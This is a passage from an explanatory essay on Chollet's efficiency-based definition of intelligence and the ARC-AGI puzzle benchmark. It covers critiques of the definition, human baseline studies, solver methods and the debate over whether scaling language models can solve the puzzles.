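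Chollet rejects a single absolute scale because he thinks we can only recognise and assess intelligence at tasks that matter to people. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so Legg and Hutter wonder whether people might have no great advantage in universal intelligence over some machine-learning algorithms. Someone who wants a measure free of human bias could accept that result, but it would be little help to someone trying to build a machine that can learn what people learn.

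The universal measure has not eliminated subjective choices either. The complexity of an environment depends on the programming language used to describe it, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple languages, but had found no elegant way to remove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which leaves the weights given to environments in need of some other justification.

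Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls both definitions "highly subjective" for a related reason. An AI's success depends on its software, its hardware and its surroundings, including the person who decides what counts as success. Changing the hardware or the surroundings can turn success into failure, so he concludes that we can't rate the software alone. He also notes that any agent is optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

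Part of this criticism applies to Chollet. If our programming language already has a command for finding the shortest route, a system's built-in route-finder shortens the solution by almost no bits, so we count the system as having little prior knowledge. The effect is limited to a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a very long solution but may matter a great deal for a short one. Bennett is less convincing when he writes that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, equates simplicity with generality, because Chollet uses the simplest program that succeeds in training as a baseline, and a system shows intelligence by going beyond it.

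Bennett prefers to define intelligence as adaptability. System A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task that B can, plus others. This comparison needs no weights, but it can't rank two systems when each can do something the other can't, which is usually the case with a person and a language model.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that Chollet's human standard is anthropocentric, and that he leaves unclear whether to test learning from labelled answers or learning by exploring without them. It also argues that a definition based on learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. But Chollet's formula allows the rate to vary, because it adds up experience step by step until the system reaches the threshold. The choice of threshold can still affect the ranking, because one system may be quicker to reach moderate skill and another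 quicker to reach a high level. Chollet's model covers both kinds of learning, because the feedback may reveal everything, something or nothing. A system might score differently on each kind, so the examiner again has to choose which to test.

Any attempt to measure a general ability involves subjective choices about which tasks to include and how to weight them. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), Hernández-Orallo describes tasks as instruments and abilities as constructs. Someone testing how well a program plays chess knows what to test, but someone testing how well it reasons has to decide which tasks reveal reasoning. This subjectivity is therefore a poor reason to prefer a rival definition whose choices are harder to see. Because of it, testers should publish their tasks and weights, and check whether a ranking holds under reasonable changes to them.

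### Computation, time and energy

Chollet's formula counts only information, but he suggests that it could also include a term for computation. He distinguishes the computation needed to run the finished skill program from the computation needed to produce it. The first matters where training data are plentiful but each answer takes a lot of computation.

He also says that information efficiency is often a proxy for efficiency in energy and risk. An animal that needs fewer attempts to learn to hunt uses less energy and takes fewer risks. But a reasoning model can use many times more computation on the same information, as o3 did when it was given many more attempts at each puzzle and no extra examples.

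Legg and Hutter think resource limits don't belong in a definition of intelligence. Other writers had included them, such as Ray Kurzweil, who defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent already faces them, so the definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the enormously capable machines it made possible were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

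The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it doesn't show that resources are irrelevant. If two people saw the same examples and one solved a puzzle in a minute while the other needed a year, Chollet's formula would score them equally, though most of us would take the difference in time as a sign of intelligence.

Bennett wants a definition that covers both how much data a system needs to adapt and how much energy it uses. To combine these into a single score, we would need to decide how much energy one bit of information is worth. The answer might differ between a battery-powered robot and a data centre, so Chollet had some reason to leave the question to particular applications. Legg and Hutter call finding the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI. Their measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners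 miss rewards while they learn. The main difference from Chollet is that they do not count prior knowledge against an agent.

### Is pretraining prior knowledge or experience?

If we are rating a finished language model, what it learned from its pretraining text counts among its priors. But we could also rate the untrained network together with its training procedure, and then the text is part of its experience.

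This choice doesn't by itself decide how intelligent the model looks, because the formula adds priors and experience together. Suppose a puzzle's solution is 100 bits long. The untrained network contains 5 of those bits, pretraining supplies another 55, and the puzzle's examples supply 20. These figures are invented, and the value and threshold are again 1.

| How we treat pretraining | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Mark |
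|---|---|---|---|---|
| As priors | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| As experience, absorbed at the first showing | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| As experience, absorbed at the tenth showing | 0.05 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Left out altogether | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

Moving the 55 bits from priors to experience leaves the mark at 0.25 if the network absorbed each lesson at once. If it needed ten showings, all ten count, and the mark falls to about a seventh of what it was. Priors can never exceed 1, however wasteful the process that produced them, but experience has no upper limit. Treating pretraining as priors therefore hides how slowly the network learned. (The difficulty stays at 0.20 on the assumption that the shortest program to do perfectly on all the text would contain whatever the text had to teach.)

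Leaving out pretraining makes the network's score twelve times higher, because the network then appears to have gone from almost nothing to a solution using only a few examples. Anyone who counts only the three examples a language model needs for a new puzzle, and so calls it a fast learner, is making this mistake.

To compare a model with a person, we also have to decide which part of human history pretraining resembles. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the human genome to the source code of a learning program, and learning within a lifetime to training. On that view, pretraining is experience, and language models need vastly more of it than children do. *Limits to Learning* instead compares prompting a pretrained model with examples to a person learning to catch a ball by trial and error, which relies on connections between nerve cells that are already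 in place. Pretraining then corresponds to what the person has before starting to learn the task.

Both parallels are loose. Evolution passes on very little information, whereas pretraining text records a great deal of what people have discovered. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a child's innate contribution as expectations about what any language can be like, without knowledge of a particular one, and holds that an ordinary language model begins with no such prior. The experimenters tried to give a model one by training it on sequences from artificial "languages", with a new language for every sequence and no natural-language text. The resulting model could pick up patterns in natural language from the text in its context, without further training. The method was pretraining, but its purpose was to supply something like an innate prior, so we can't classify the results of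 a process by its name alone.

Chollet counts innate learning strategies as part of intelligence. If pretraining teaches a model general ways to learn, as well as facts about the world, then some of what it supplies would count as intelligence rather than as an unfair advantage or practice at the task. The formula partly allows for this, since a general strategy is unlikely to contain much information about the solution to any one puzzle.

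*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measures how much general training reduces the later need for practice. The experimenters trained models without the examples that teach a particular skill, then supplied those examples and counted the tokens (words or fragments of text) a model needed to reach a fixed level of competence. They compared this count with that of a model of the same size that started from scratch. The generally trained models needed 30% as many tokens in chess, 24% in web text and 38% in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters. These figures apply to models given as much general training as a model taught the skill from the outset would have needed to reach that level.

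General training had thus removed about two thirds of the practice, a considerable benefit to anyone who already has the trained model. But the percentages do not include the tokens used in general training. If those also count as experience, the total could be larger than for a model that studied only the one skill. General training also serves many other skills, though, so its tokens should be divided among them.

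Whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience depends on what we are rating. A company deciding whether to use a finished model on a new task can treat pretraining as prior knowledge. A researcher asking whether the method of building language models learns efficiently should treat pretraining as experience. Chollet's framework allows either, but a claim about the method doesn't follow from a result about the finished model.

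### What a system can do

A more basic objection is that efficient learning is the wrong thing to measure. Chollet treats his lookup table as a clear case of skill without intelligence. Legg and Hutter consider a similar machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, a table of questions and answers so large that it could pass for a person in conversation. Unlike Chollet, they would call an agent intelligent if it succeeded in a sufficiently wide range of environments, whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

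They accept that nobody could build such a table, and this gives Chollet his best reply. Real systems are prepared for only some situations, so we want to know what they will do in the others. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure if the task, exactly as specified, is all we want done. It becomes inadequate when a system must handle situations its makers did not plan for. *AI Learning Efficiency* similarly argues that a system that cannot learn would be narrow by definition, whatever else it could do.

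The reply explains why learning matters, but not why it should matter more than everything else. A system that can already do most of what people are paid to do will affect wages and security whether it learned from a hundred examples or a trillion. Definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work, such as the one Knoop traced to OpenAI, suit people who care about those effects, but they have weaknesses as measures of intelligence. A company could meet such a definition with a separate program for each job, trained on years of that job's records. The standard also changes with the economy, because which work is valuable depends partly on what machines already do.

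A third approach measures a profile of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through more than a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, each contribute 10% to the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. The paper distinguishes this standard from the economic one and does not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

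The profile shows where a system is weak, which a single efficiency score would not. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for working memory. It got 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to Chollet's fluid intelligence. That ability accounts for just a tenth of the total, so a developer could raise the overall score a long way by adding knowledge and practised skill.

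*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the fixed list of abilities as a strength, because a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient selection of them. But it notes that the list's breadth is coverage of different domains, not the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that a person with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually functions poorly overall, so it compares models under different rules for combining the ten scores. The ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas multiplying the scores would give GPT-5 a zero.

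That zero would come from long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Chollet's formula would not reveal this weakness because it assumes that a system starts every task with only its built-in knowledge. A system that learned each skill efficiently and then forgot it would score the same as one that remembered it.

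## How do the ARC puzzles test it?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, so a practical test has to measure the same quantity indirectly. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, is designed to keep most of the formula's terms constant. Every solver faces unfamiliar puzzles, gets the same few examples of each, and needs only knowledge that nearly all people share. If those conditions hold, a solver that solves more puzzles has made better use of the same information.

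### The format

In each example pair, an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid, and the solver has to construct the output for a test grid. A few puzzles have two or three test grids, and the solver must get all of them right. The puzzles Chollet published in 2019 have 3.3 example pairs on average. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

The layout resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from several candidates. ARC gives the solver no candidates, so the solver must decide the height and width of the answer and fill in every cell. An answer with any wrong cell earns nothing, and the final score is the percentage of puzzles solved. Random guessing is very unlikely to work, since even a 3 by 3 grid has a billion possible colourings.

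The 2019 rules allowed three attempts at each test grid, and after each attempt the solver learned only whether the answer was right. Chollet thought three attempts would be enough to cover slightly ambiguous puzzles and slips in filling in the grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the current limit as two.

People see coloured squares on a screen, whereas a language model usually receives the grids as lists of digits, where each digit stands for a colour. The information is the same, but people have a visual system that picks out shapes at a glance.

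### A worked puzzle

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a puzzle small enough to write out in digits. Here 0 is the background.

```
          input    output

Pair 1    1 0      1 1
          0 0      1 1

Pair 2    0 0      4 4
          4 0      4 4

Pair 3    0 0      6 6
          6 0      6 6

Test      0 0      ? ?
          0 8      ? ?
```

Pair 1 fits several rules. We might fill the grid with colour 1, with the colour of the top-left cell, or with whatever colour the input contains besides the background. Pair 2 rules out the first two, because its output is all 4s and its top-left cell is background. Pair 3 fits the remaining rule, which is to fill the grid with the colour of the one coloured cell. The test grid contains a single 8, so the answer is a 2 by 2 grid of 8s.

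Other rules also fit the examples. In all three pairs the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, so a program might copy the colour from that column. It would fail on the test grid, which has only background there. This is generalisation difficulty on a very small scale, because a rule that fits every example does not solve the test. A program that filled the grid with the highest digit would get the right answer, even though the digits are arbitrary labels for colours. It would score the same as a program that found the intended rule, since only the finished grid is scored.

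Most puzzles require more than this. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, describe one in which any group of fewer than three connected cells of the same colour turns green and everything else stays the same. The solver has to see cells as groups, count them and apply a condition. In some of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, a diagonal line rebounds from an obstacle, or the answer is the shape that appears most often. The grids are still images, but people treat the input and output as the start and end of an event.

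### How the design follows from the definition

Generalisation difficulty requires tasks that nobody has prepared for, so each puzzle has its own rule, and solving one should not reveal the rule of the next. Chollet aimed to test broad generalisation, the middle level of his scale. The puzzles differ from one another but are recognisably the same kind of task.

Chollet published 400 training puzzles so that people could take a mock test, developers could check their programs, and a program could become familiar with Core Knowledge. He did not expect practice on them to improve people's scores, though he said someone should test this. In a later study by Ahn and colleagues, participants worked through up to 75 puzzles, learning after each attempt whether they were right. As they went on, they started their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. A session could last two hours, so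 tiredness may have hidden some benefit from practice, but there was no sign of a large one.

Each puzzle limits a solver's experience by giving only a few examples. Three pairs are far too few for a method that learns a pattern from thousands of labelled cases. Chollet also tried to choose tasks for which nobody could easily generate more data, because a developer could use that data to train a solver to higher skill. But this limits only what a solver sees of each puzzle during the test. ARC Prize's current testing policy doesn't limit the computation or money spent on pretraining a model. The test therefore controls experience only if earlier training contained little that was relevant to the hidden puzzles.

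To equalise priors, the puzzles rely only on Core Knowledge and involve no quantity much above ten. This ensures that solvers have the knowledge they need, but it can't stop some from having more. A developer who studies the public puzzles and writes routines for their recurring operations gives a program more relevant priors than a child has.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the designers also look for tasks that are "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Such tasks can reveal a gap between people and machines, but they are not a representative sample of what people do, so a low score doesn't show how far machines lag behind people in general.

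### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

The organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden so that developers can't prepare for them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists four sets:

| Set | Puzzles | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Developing a system |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Checking a finished system |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | Commercial models under test | Scores for closed models, from mid-2024 |
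| Private evaluation | 100 | Competition entries, running offline | Final rankings in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 |

Chollet's paper gives the size of the private set as 200, but the competitions used 100.

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their makers' computers, so testing one means sending its maker the puzzles. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but it calls the set only semi-private because it acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time.

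The puzzle sets differ in difficulty, so a score means little unless we know which set it comes from. When ARC Prize (2024) announced that year's winners, it listed scores on both the public and semi-private evaluation puzzles. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on the semi-private ones, and one leading entry scored 62.8% and 47.5%. Another leading entry did about equally well on both. Some of the gap may exist because developers could study the public puzzles, but ARC Prize also says that the public puzzles are easier.

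### How well people do

In 2019 Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs, working separately, had solved each puzzle. Two people then tried the private set, scoring 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. These results show that the puzzles are solvable, but two or three people are too small and probably too unusual a sample to show how well people in general do.

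Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) at New York University ran the first larger study, *Fast and flexible*. They recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They used 40 of the public training puzzles, leaving out any with more than one test grid or an answer larger than 15 by 15. Each person got ten puzzles and three attempts at each. The average success rate per puzzle was 83.8%, and the hardest puzzle's rate was 38.1%. Puzzles that depended on logic, rotations or flips tended to be difficult, while simple changes of colour were easy.

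*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, covered all 800 public puzzles. Most of its 1,729 online workers were assigned five random puzzles each, so about ten people tried each one. With three attempts per puzzle, the average success rate was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person.

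Ahn and colleagues gave the same 75 training puzzles to two groups. Forty people, recruited through a university job board, worked under supervision on a video call and solved about 90%. A group of 220 online workers solved about 80%.

| Study | Participants | Puzzles | Average solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early testers | 2 people | Private | 97% and 98% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 95 online workers | 40 easier public training | 83.8% |
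| LeGris and colleagues | 783 online workers | 400 public training | 76.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 946 online workers | 400 public evaluation | 64.2% |
| Ahn and colleagues | 40 supervised participants | 75 public training | about 90% |
| Ahn and colleagues | 220 online workers | The same 75 | about 80% |

The choice of puzzles accounts for part of the spread. Johnson and colleagues avoided large grids. LeGris and colleagues found the evaluation puzzles clearly harder than the training ones, but could not explain why. Their participants spent longer on the evaluation puzzles and solved fewer of them.

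People's average score on the evaluation puzzles rose from 47.8% after one attempt to 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. Today's rules give machines two attempts, so 60.2% is the comparable human score. People corrected some of their mistakes after learning only that their first answer was wrong. A program that used GPT-4o to write candidate solutions gained much less from a second attempt, rising from 38.5% to 42%.

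Human scores can also vary with the participants and their working conditions. Ahn and colleagues found a difference of ten percentage points between supervised and online participants on identical puzzles, even after excluding online workers who solved ten or fewer. The supervised participants received $30, while the online workers received $5 plus a small bonus for each correct answer. But the online workers also had to switch between two screens to see the examples and draw the answer, so we can't attribute the whole difference to effort or ability.

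Low effort probably pulls down the averages for online workers. In the evaluation half of the study by LeGris and colleagues, 16.7% of participants solved nothing, while 33.8% solved everything they tried. A quarter left without finishing. The researchers estimated that the average would have been 55.9% if the people who left had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. They say their averages show what a paid internet worker will typically do at a given rate of pay, and are not a universal measure of human ability.

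They put more weight on the 98.8% of puzzles that somebody solved, because it shows what human minds can do in principle. But that figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of about ten people solved it, and no individual scored that high. A machine scoring 70% on the public evaluation set would beat the average online worker but fall far short of the group's combined score. The ARC Prize's target of 85%, which applies to the private set, is above every average for online workers but below the scores of the two early testers and the average of the supervised group. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on ARC-AGI-2 that nobody had measured a reliable human baseline on the first version's hidden puzzles. A claim that a system has reached "human level" on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore unclear unless it specifies which humans and which puzzles.

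Estimates of how long people take also vary. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 30 seconds per puzzle. Johnson and colleagues recorded just over three minutes, including 36 seconds before the first action. Thirty seconds may be enough to see the rule in an easy puzzle, but not to draw the answer in the editor used in Johnson and colleagues' study.

### Weaknesses that the designers admitted

In the paper that introduced ARC, Chollet called it a work in progress and listed its faults. He had not measured how much generalisation any puzzle required. He also had not shown that scores on the test predict performance at anything else, which psychologists call validity. The test had only 1,000 puzzles, some of which might overlap, so a developer might find a shortcut that required no intelligence. He planned public competitions partly because he expected entrants to find any such shortcut quickly.

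Most of the successful entries in the 2020 ARC competition used brute-force program search. A program of this kind has a library of operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring its largest shape. It tries them one at a time, then in pairs, then in longer chains, and keeps any chain that turns every example input into the right output. With 100 operations there are 10,000 chains of two and a million chains of three, which a computer can check quickly. The winner solved 20% of the private puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one entry. Chollet and colleagues concluded from the combined result that nearly half the set might be solvable by brute force, with little of the abstract reasoning they wanted to test.

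Brute-force search is close to what Chollet recommended in 2019. He suggested building a programming language from Core Knowledge concepts, using it to generate candidate programs, and submitting the answers of the three most promising. But he expected a good solver to reuse pieces of earlier solutions and judge which candidates were likely, whereas a brute-force program just works through the possibilities.

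ARC Prize later defended the distinction by saying that intelligence means finding a solution efficiently rather than exhaustively. This view is reasonable, but it goes beyond the 2019 formula, which counts information and ignores computation. Under the formula, the 2020 programs rate lower for a different reason, because their developers wrote the operations themselves after studying hundreds of public puzzles, and that knowledge counts as priors. The winning program solved 57.5% of the 40 puzzles that Johnson and colleagues used, but its successes were only weakly related to how easy people found each puzzle.

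The private set became less reliable as a test over time. All four competitions used the same 100 puzzles, and by the end of 2024 the organisers had given out roughly 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals very little, but a developer who adds a routine for symmetrical patterns and sees the score rise by a point learns something about the hidden puzzles and will keep the routine. After thousands of such trials, entries may do better on those 100 puzzles than they would on new ones. The set was also small enough for luck to affect scores. A system able to solve half of all such puzzles would score below 45% or above 55% on over a quarter of random sets of 100.

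The test could not distinguish among the best solvers. Chollet and colleagues estimate that people with high fluid intelligence could solve over 97% of the puzzles without much effort, so a machine with a similar score might match or far exceed them. Chollet's team designed ARC-AGI-2 to correct this and the first version's other faults.

The most basic weakness is that the score does not measure efficiency, which is what Chollet had set out to measure. Each puzzle is marked only right or wrong, so someone who sees the rule after one example pair scores the same as someone who needs all three. Chollet recognised this and described a better method, in which the solver would ask for new test inputs one at a time, answer each, and learn whether it was right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed before it could answer reliably. He called this a more direct measure of intelligence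 as he had defined it, but ARC-AGI-1 never worked that way.

### What would a pass mean?

Before any machine came close, Chollet predicted that people would be able to program a human-level ARC solver by showing it a handful of examples. It would then perform a wide range of tasks that normally require human fluid intelligence. He reasoned that people's scores on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict their success at many kinds of mental work, and that a solver built on the same innate knowledge as people should be able to learn roughly the same things.

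The first reason is in tension with Chollet's discussion of chess, where he warns against inferring general ability from a machine's skill the way we do from a person's. He saw this danger and called his claims highly speculative. He compared them to Newell's hopes for chess and said they might prove entirely wrong, especially if ARC had shortcuts he had not foreseen.

The ARC Prize's organisers did not equate a pass with AGI either. Their guide, in a passage that counts a 34% solution among the best, repeats Chollet's advice that the first system to solve ARC need not be a full AGI, and that a narrow system that could handle such problems might still be a major breakthrough. When ARC Prize announced the 2024 results, shortly before o3's score became public, it took the unclaimed prize as strong evidence that no solution existed yet and that AGI still needed new ideas.

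Chollet had also proposed that once machines could solve the puzzles, researchers could measure how well the machines' scores predicted their usefulness across a range of real tasks.

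## What did Chollet say scaling could not do?

Chollet argued that scaling, by which he meant larger pretraining runs, gives a language model more skills but does not make it better at handling unfamiliar problems. He made this argument before the public had seen any reasoning model, most fully in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, on 11 June 2024, the day the ARC Prize opened.

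### Stored procedures and new ones

Chollet describes a language model as a memory that holds small procedures as well as facts. Given a problem, it retrieves a procedure that fits and puts in the new values. Patel read out a school problem about fractions of a class of 30 students, from a benchmark on which leading models scored about 95%. Chollet answered that a memorised template was enough to solve it. He was willing to call this reasoning in one sense, but he cared more about the ability to build a new procedure on the spot from pieces of old ones when no template fits.

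One of Chollet's examples was the Caesar cipher, a code that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could apply it with a shift of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed with a shift of nine. A model that had the general method would handle every shift equally well.

Chollet's main evidence was ARC, a set of puzzles that can each be solved by a short program, though each needs a different one. He argued that models failed at the puzzles because they were unfamiliar, and he rejected two other explanations. The first was that the models lacked knowledge, but they had far more of it than a child who could solve the puzzles. The second was that the models could not handle the grid format, but a model with some extra training on particular puzzles could solve slight variations of them.

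Chollet did not expect larger models to lose this failing. He accepted the scaling laws, which relate the computation used to train a model to its performance, but he objected to the benchmarks used to measure that performance. If stored procedures are enough to do well on a test, a model that stores more of them will score higher. He said that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but generalised no further. He attributed this to the design of neural networks. A neural network is a curve fitted to its training data, so it is reliable only for cases close to those data, which he classed as local generalisation on his 2019 scale. And because the world keeps changing, no training set can include everything a system will meet.

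When Patel pressed him, Chollet agreed that language models generalise to some degree, because they have too few weights to store everything separately and must reuse pieces of one procedure in another. He also agreed that larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples, as long as the patterns resemble what they have already learned. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his statement that scaling does not increase a system's intelligence "one bit". He could reply that the reusable pieces are priors, which his formula counts against a system, but he named no general way to tell a retrieved procedure from a newly composed one. When Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary, Chollet assumed that it had found a suitable template in its training data. If we can explain every success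 that way, then only a test like ARC could prove him wrong.

### The charge against OpenAI

Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said the company had stopped publishing its methods and other leading laboratories had followed, so researchers could no longer build on one another's best work. Excitement about its products had also drawn people and money into language models, which he called an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. He recalled that around 2015 the field had perhaps a thousandth as many people but progressed faster because they explored more directions.

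He did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Secrecy slows other researchers down whichever approach is right, but the concentration of resources has delayed AGI only if language models are a detour. The part of the charge about resources therefore depends on his critique being correct, so it can't be used as evidence for that critique.

The prize was a response to both complaints. Winners had to publish, and The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reports that the prize was meant to steer the field back towards systems that adapt to new situations. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* quotes Knoop's slogan, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed."

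### Search guided by intuition

The new idea Chollet favoured was to combine deep learning with program synthesis, because he thought their weaknesses were complementary. Training a neural network uses computation efficiently, because the error at each step shows which way to adjust the weights, but it needs a great many examples. A program search can find a general rule from one or two examples, but it has no such guidance, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length.

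Chollet described the hybrid to Patel as a search with neural networks inside it, which assembles a program one step at a time. One network suggests the most promising next step, and another judges whether to continue with the partial program or go back and try something else. A mathematician looking for a proof similarly combines intuition about the shape of the argument with explicit checking of each step. Chollet said that something like this would solve ARC. He thought AI already had the memory it needed but lacked the search, which he considered the hard part.

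### Three claims to keep apart

People have used "scaling will not solve ARC" to mean at least three things:

- (a) Larger pretraining alone will not produce a model that passes ARC.
- (b) No system built on a language model will pass ARC.
- (c) Systems built on language models will not learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

Chollet made claim (a), but only about pretraining that does not try to anticipate the test. He told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. He allowed that one might do so if its developers generated enough ARC-like puzzles to overlap with the hidden ones, which he considered cheating. He was much firmer about the wider goal, and said that for years he had predicted that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI.

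Chollet rejected the idea of a language model answering alone, with its weights frozen. He did not make claim (b). He expected the winning solution to draw on deep learning, and probably on language models, and he said that adding a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, would be perfectly legitimate. Headlines such as Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* and his own talk of an off-ramp make it easy to attribute the stronger view to him. When Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% would put us on track for AGI, he replied "Quite possibly, yes", again on condition that nobody had trained it to anticipate the test.

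He asserted claim (c) confidently about the systems of the time. The best ARC solver based on a language model had trained on millions of generated puzzles. He said a five-year-old who had never seen an intelligence test could solve more than half of the real ARC puzzles, but he cited no study of five-year-olds. He thought the inefficiency was inherent in any model that is only a fitted curve, but he expected hybrids to learn from two or three examples.

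### What his critics replied in 2024

Patel found it striking that models failed at such simple puzzles, and he admitted that the explanations he had heard from believers in scaling seemed contrived. Even so, he put several of their arguments to Chollet.

One possible explanation for the failures was that the models could not see the puzzles properly. A person given ARC grids as strings of digits would struggle too, so models trained on images might do much better. Chollet thought the grids were small and simple enough for this not to matter, but evidence published a week later went against him. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and was poor even at 8 by 8. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, also reported that better descriptions of the grids and better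 worked examples raised the score from 25% to 30% for the same number of attempts. Unfamiliarity was therefore not the only obstacle, but a gain of only five points suggests that it was not a minor one.

Patel also argued that people need practice, since nobody learns calculus from the axioms of set theory and children drill algebra for years. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs a stock of knowledge to work with and that much of what schools teach is memorised procedure, but he said people can also handle problems that no memorised procedure fits. Patel countered that Chollet was calling the same skill learning in a child and memorisation in a machine. Chollet, however, judges both by how they handle such problems. This standard is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because we often don't know whether it has memorised a procedure that fits.

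Patel suggested that models might be at the low end of a scale that also includes people, since by his count the models of 2024 had fewer than a trillion weights, while a human brain has perhaps 10 to 30 trillion connections. Chollet agreed that the difference was a matter of degree, but held that moving further along the scale required a better design. He pointed to evidence that differences in intelligence between people are mostly genetic, and said that no amount of teaching turns an ordinary person into Einstein.

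The most important disagreement was over how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to a pretrained model. According to Patel, the most optimistic researchers he knew did not believe that pretraining was enough, so they and Chollet both accepted something close to claim (a). These researchers planned to use reinforcement learning to encourage the chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They expected this to be fairly easy once a large model had supplied the underlying knowledge. Chollet thought that adding reasoning was nearly the whole problem, and he called its difficulty an empirical question. Developers went on to make reasoning models in roughly the way Patel described.

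### Four slow years

Until 2023 the leading ARC solvers did not use language models. Brute-force program search won the 2020 competition, which drew 913 teams according to *ARC-AGI-3*. No entry based on deep learning got above 1%. Over the next few years, entrants mostly improved the library of operations used in the search. By the end of 2023 the best score was 33%.

In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) attribute the slow progress on the benchmark to a lack of progress towards AGI. They argue that the field spent that period building larger models that were no more general than earlier ones. ARC Prize also said progress had stalled because every notable system used the same approach.

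Plain language models at the time had low scores, which supports claim (a), but not all were close to zero. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set, giving a single direct answer to each puzzle. Under the same conditions, Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 18%.

The flat competition scores are weaker evidence, because few people were trying. Knoop told Patel that hardly anyone he asked had heard of ARC. The competition rules also kept out the largest models by requiring entries to run offline on modest hardware. Chollet believed the big laboratories had tried the test privately and kept quiet about bad results. Once there was a million dollars in prizes, the top score rose more in five months than it had in the previous three years.

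### Sampling thousands of programs

Greenblatt began his project a few days before Patel recorded the interview and published the result within a week of its release. He did not ask GPT-4o for the answer to a puzzle. He asked it to write Python programs that might turn each input grid into its output. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and as text, including lists of which cells form connected shapes and which cells change between input and output. The prompt also contains several worked examples, with careful reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand.
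2. It reasons about the rule and writes a program. It does this about 5,000 times for each puzzle, with varying results.
3. A computer runs every program on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
4. The system picks the 12 most promising failures and shows GPT-4o what each one actually produced. GPT-4o then writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. The programs that get every example right vote on the test grid, and the three most popular answers go forward.

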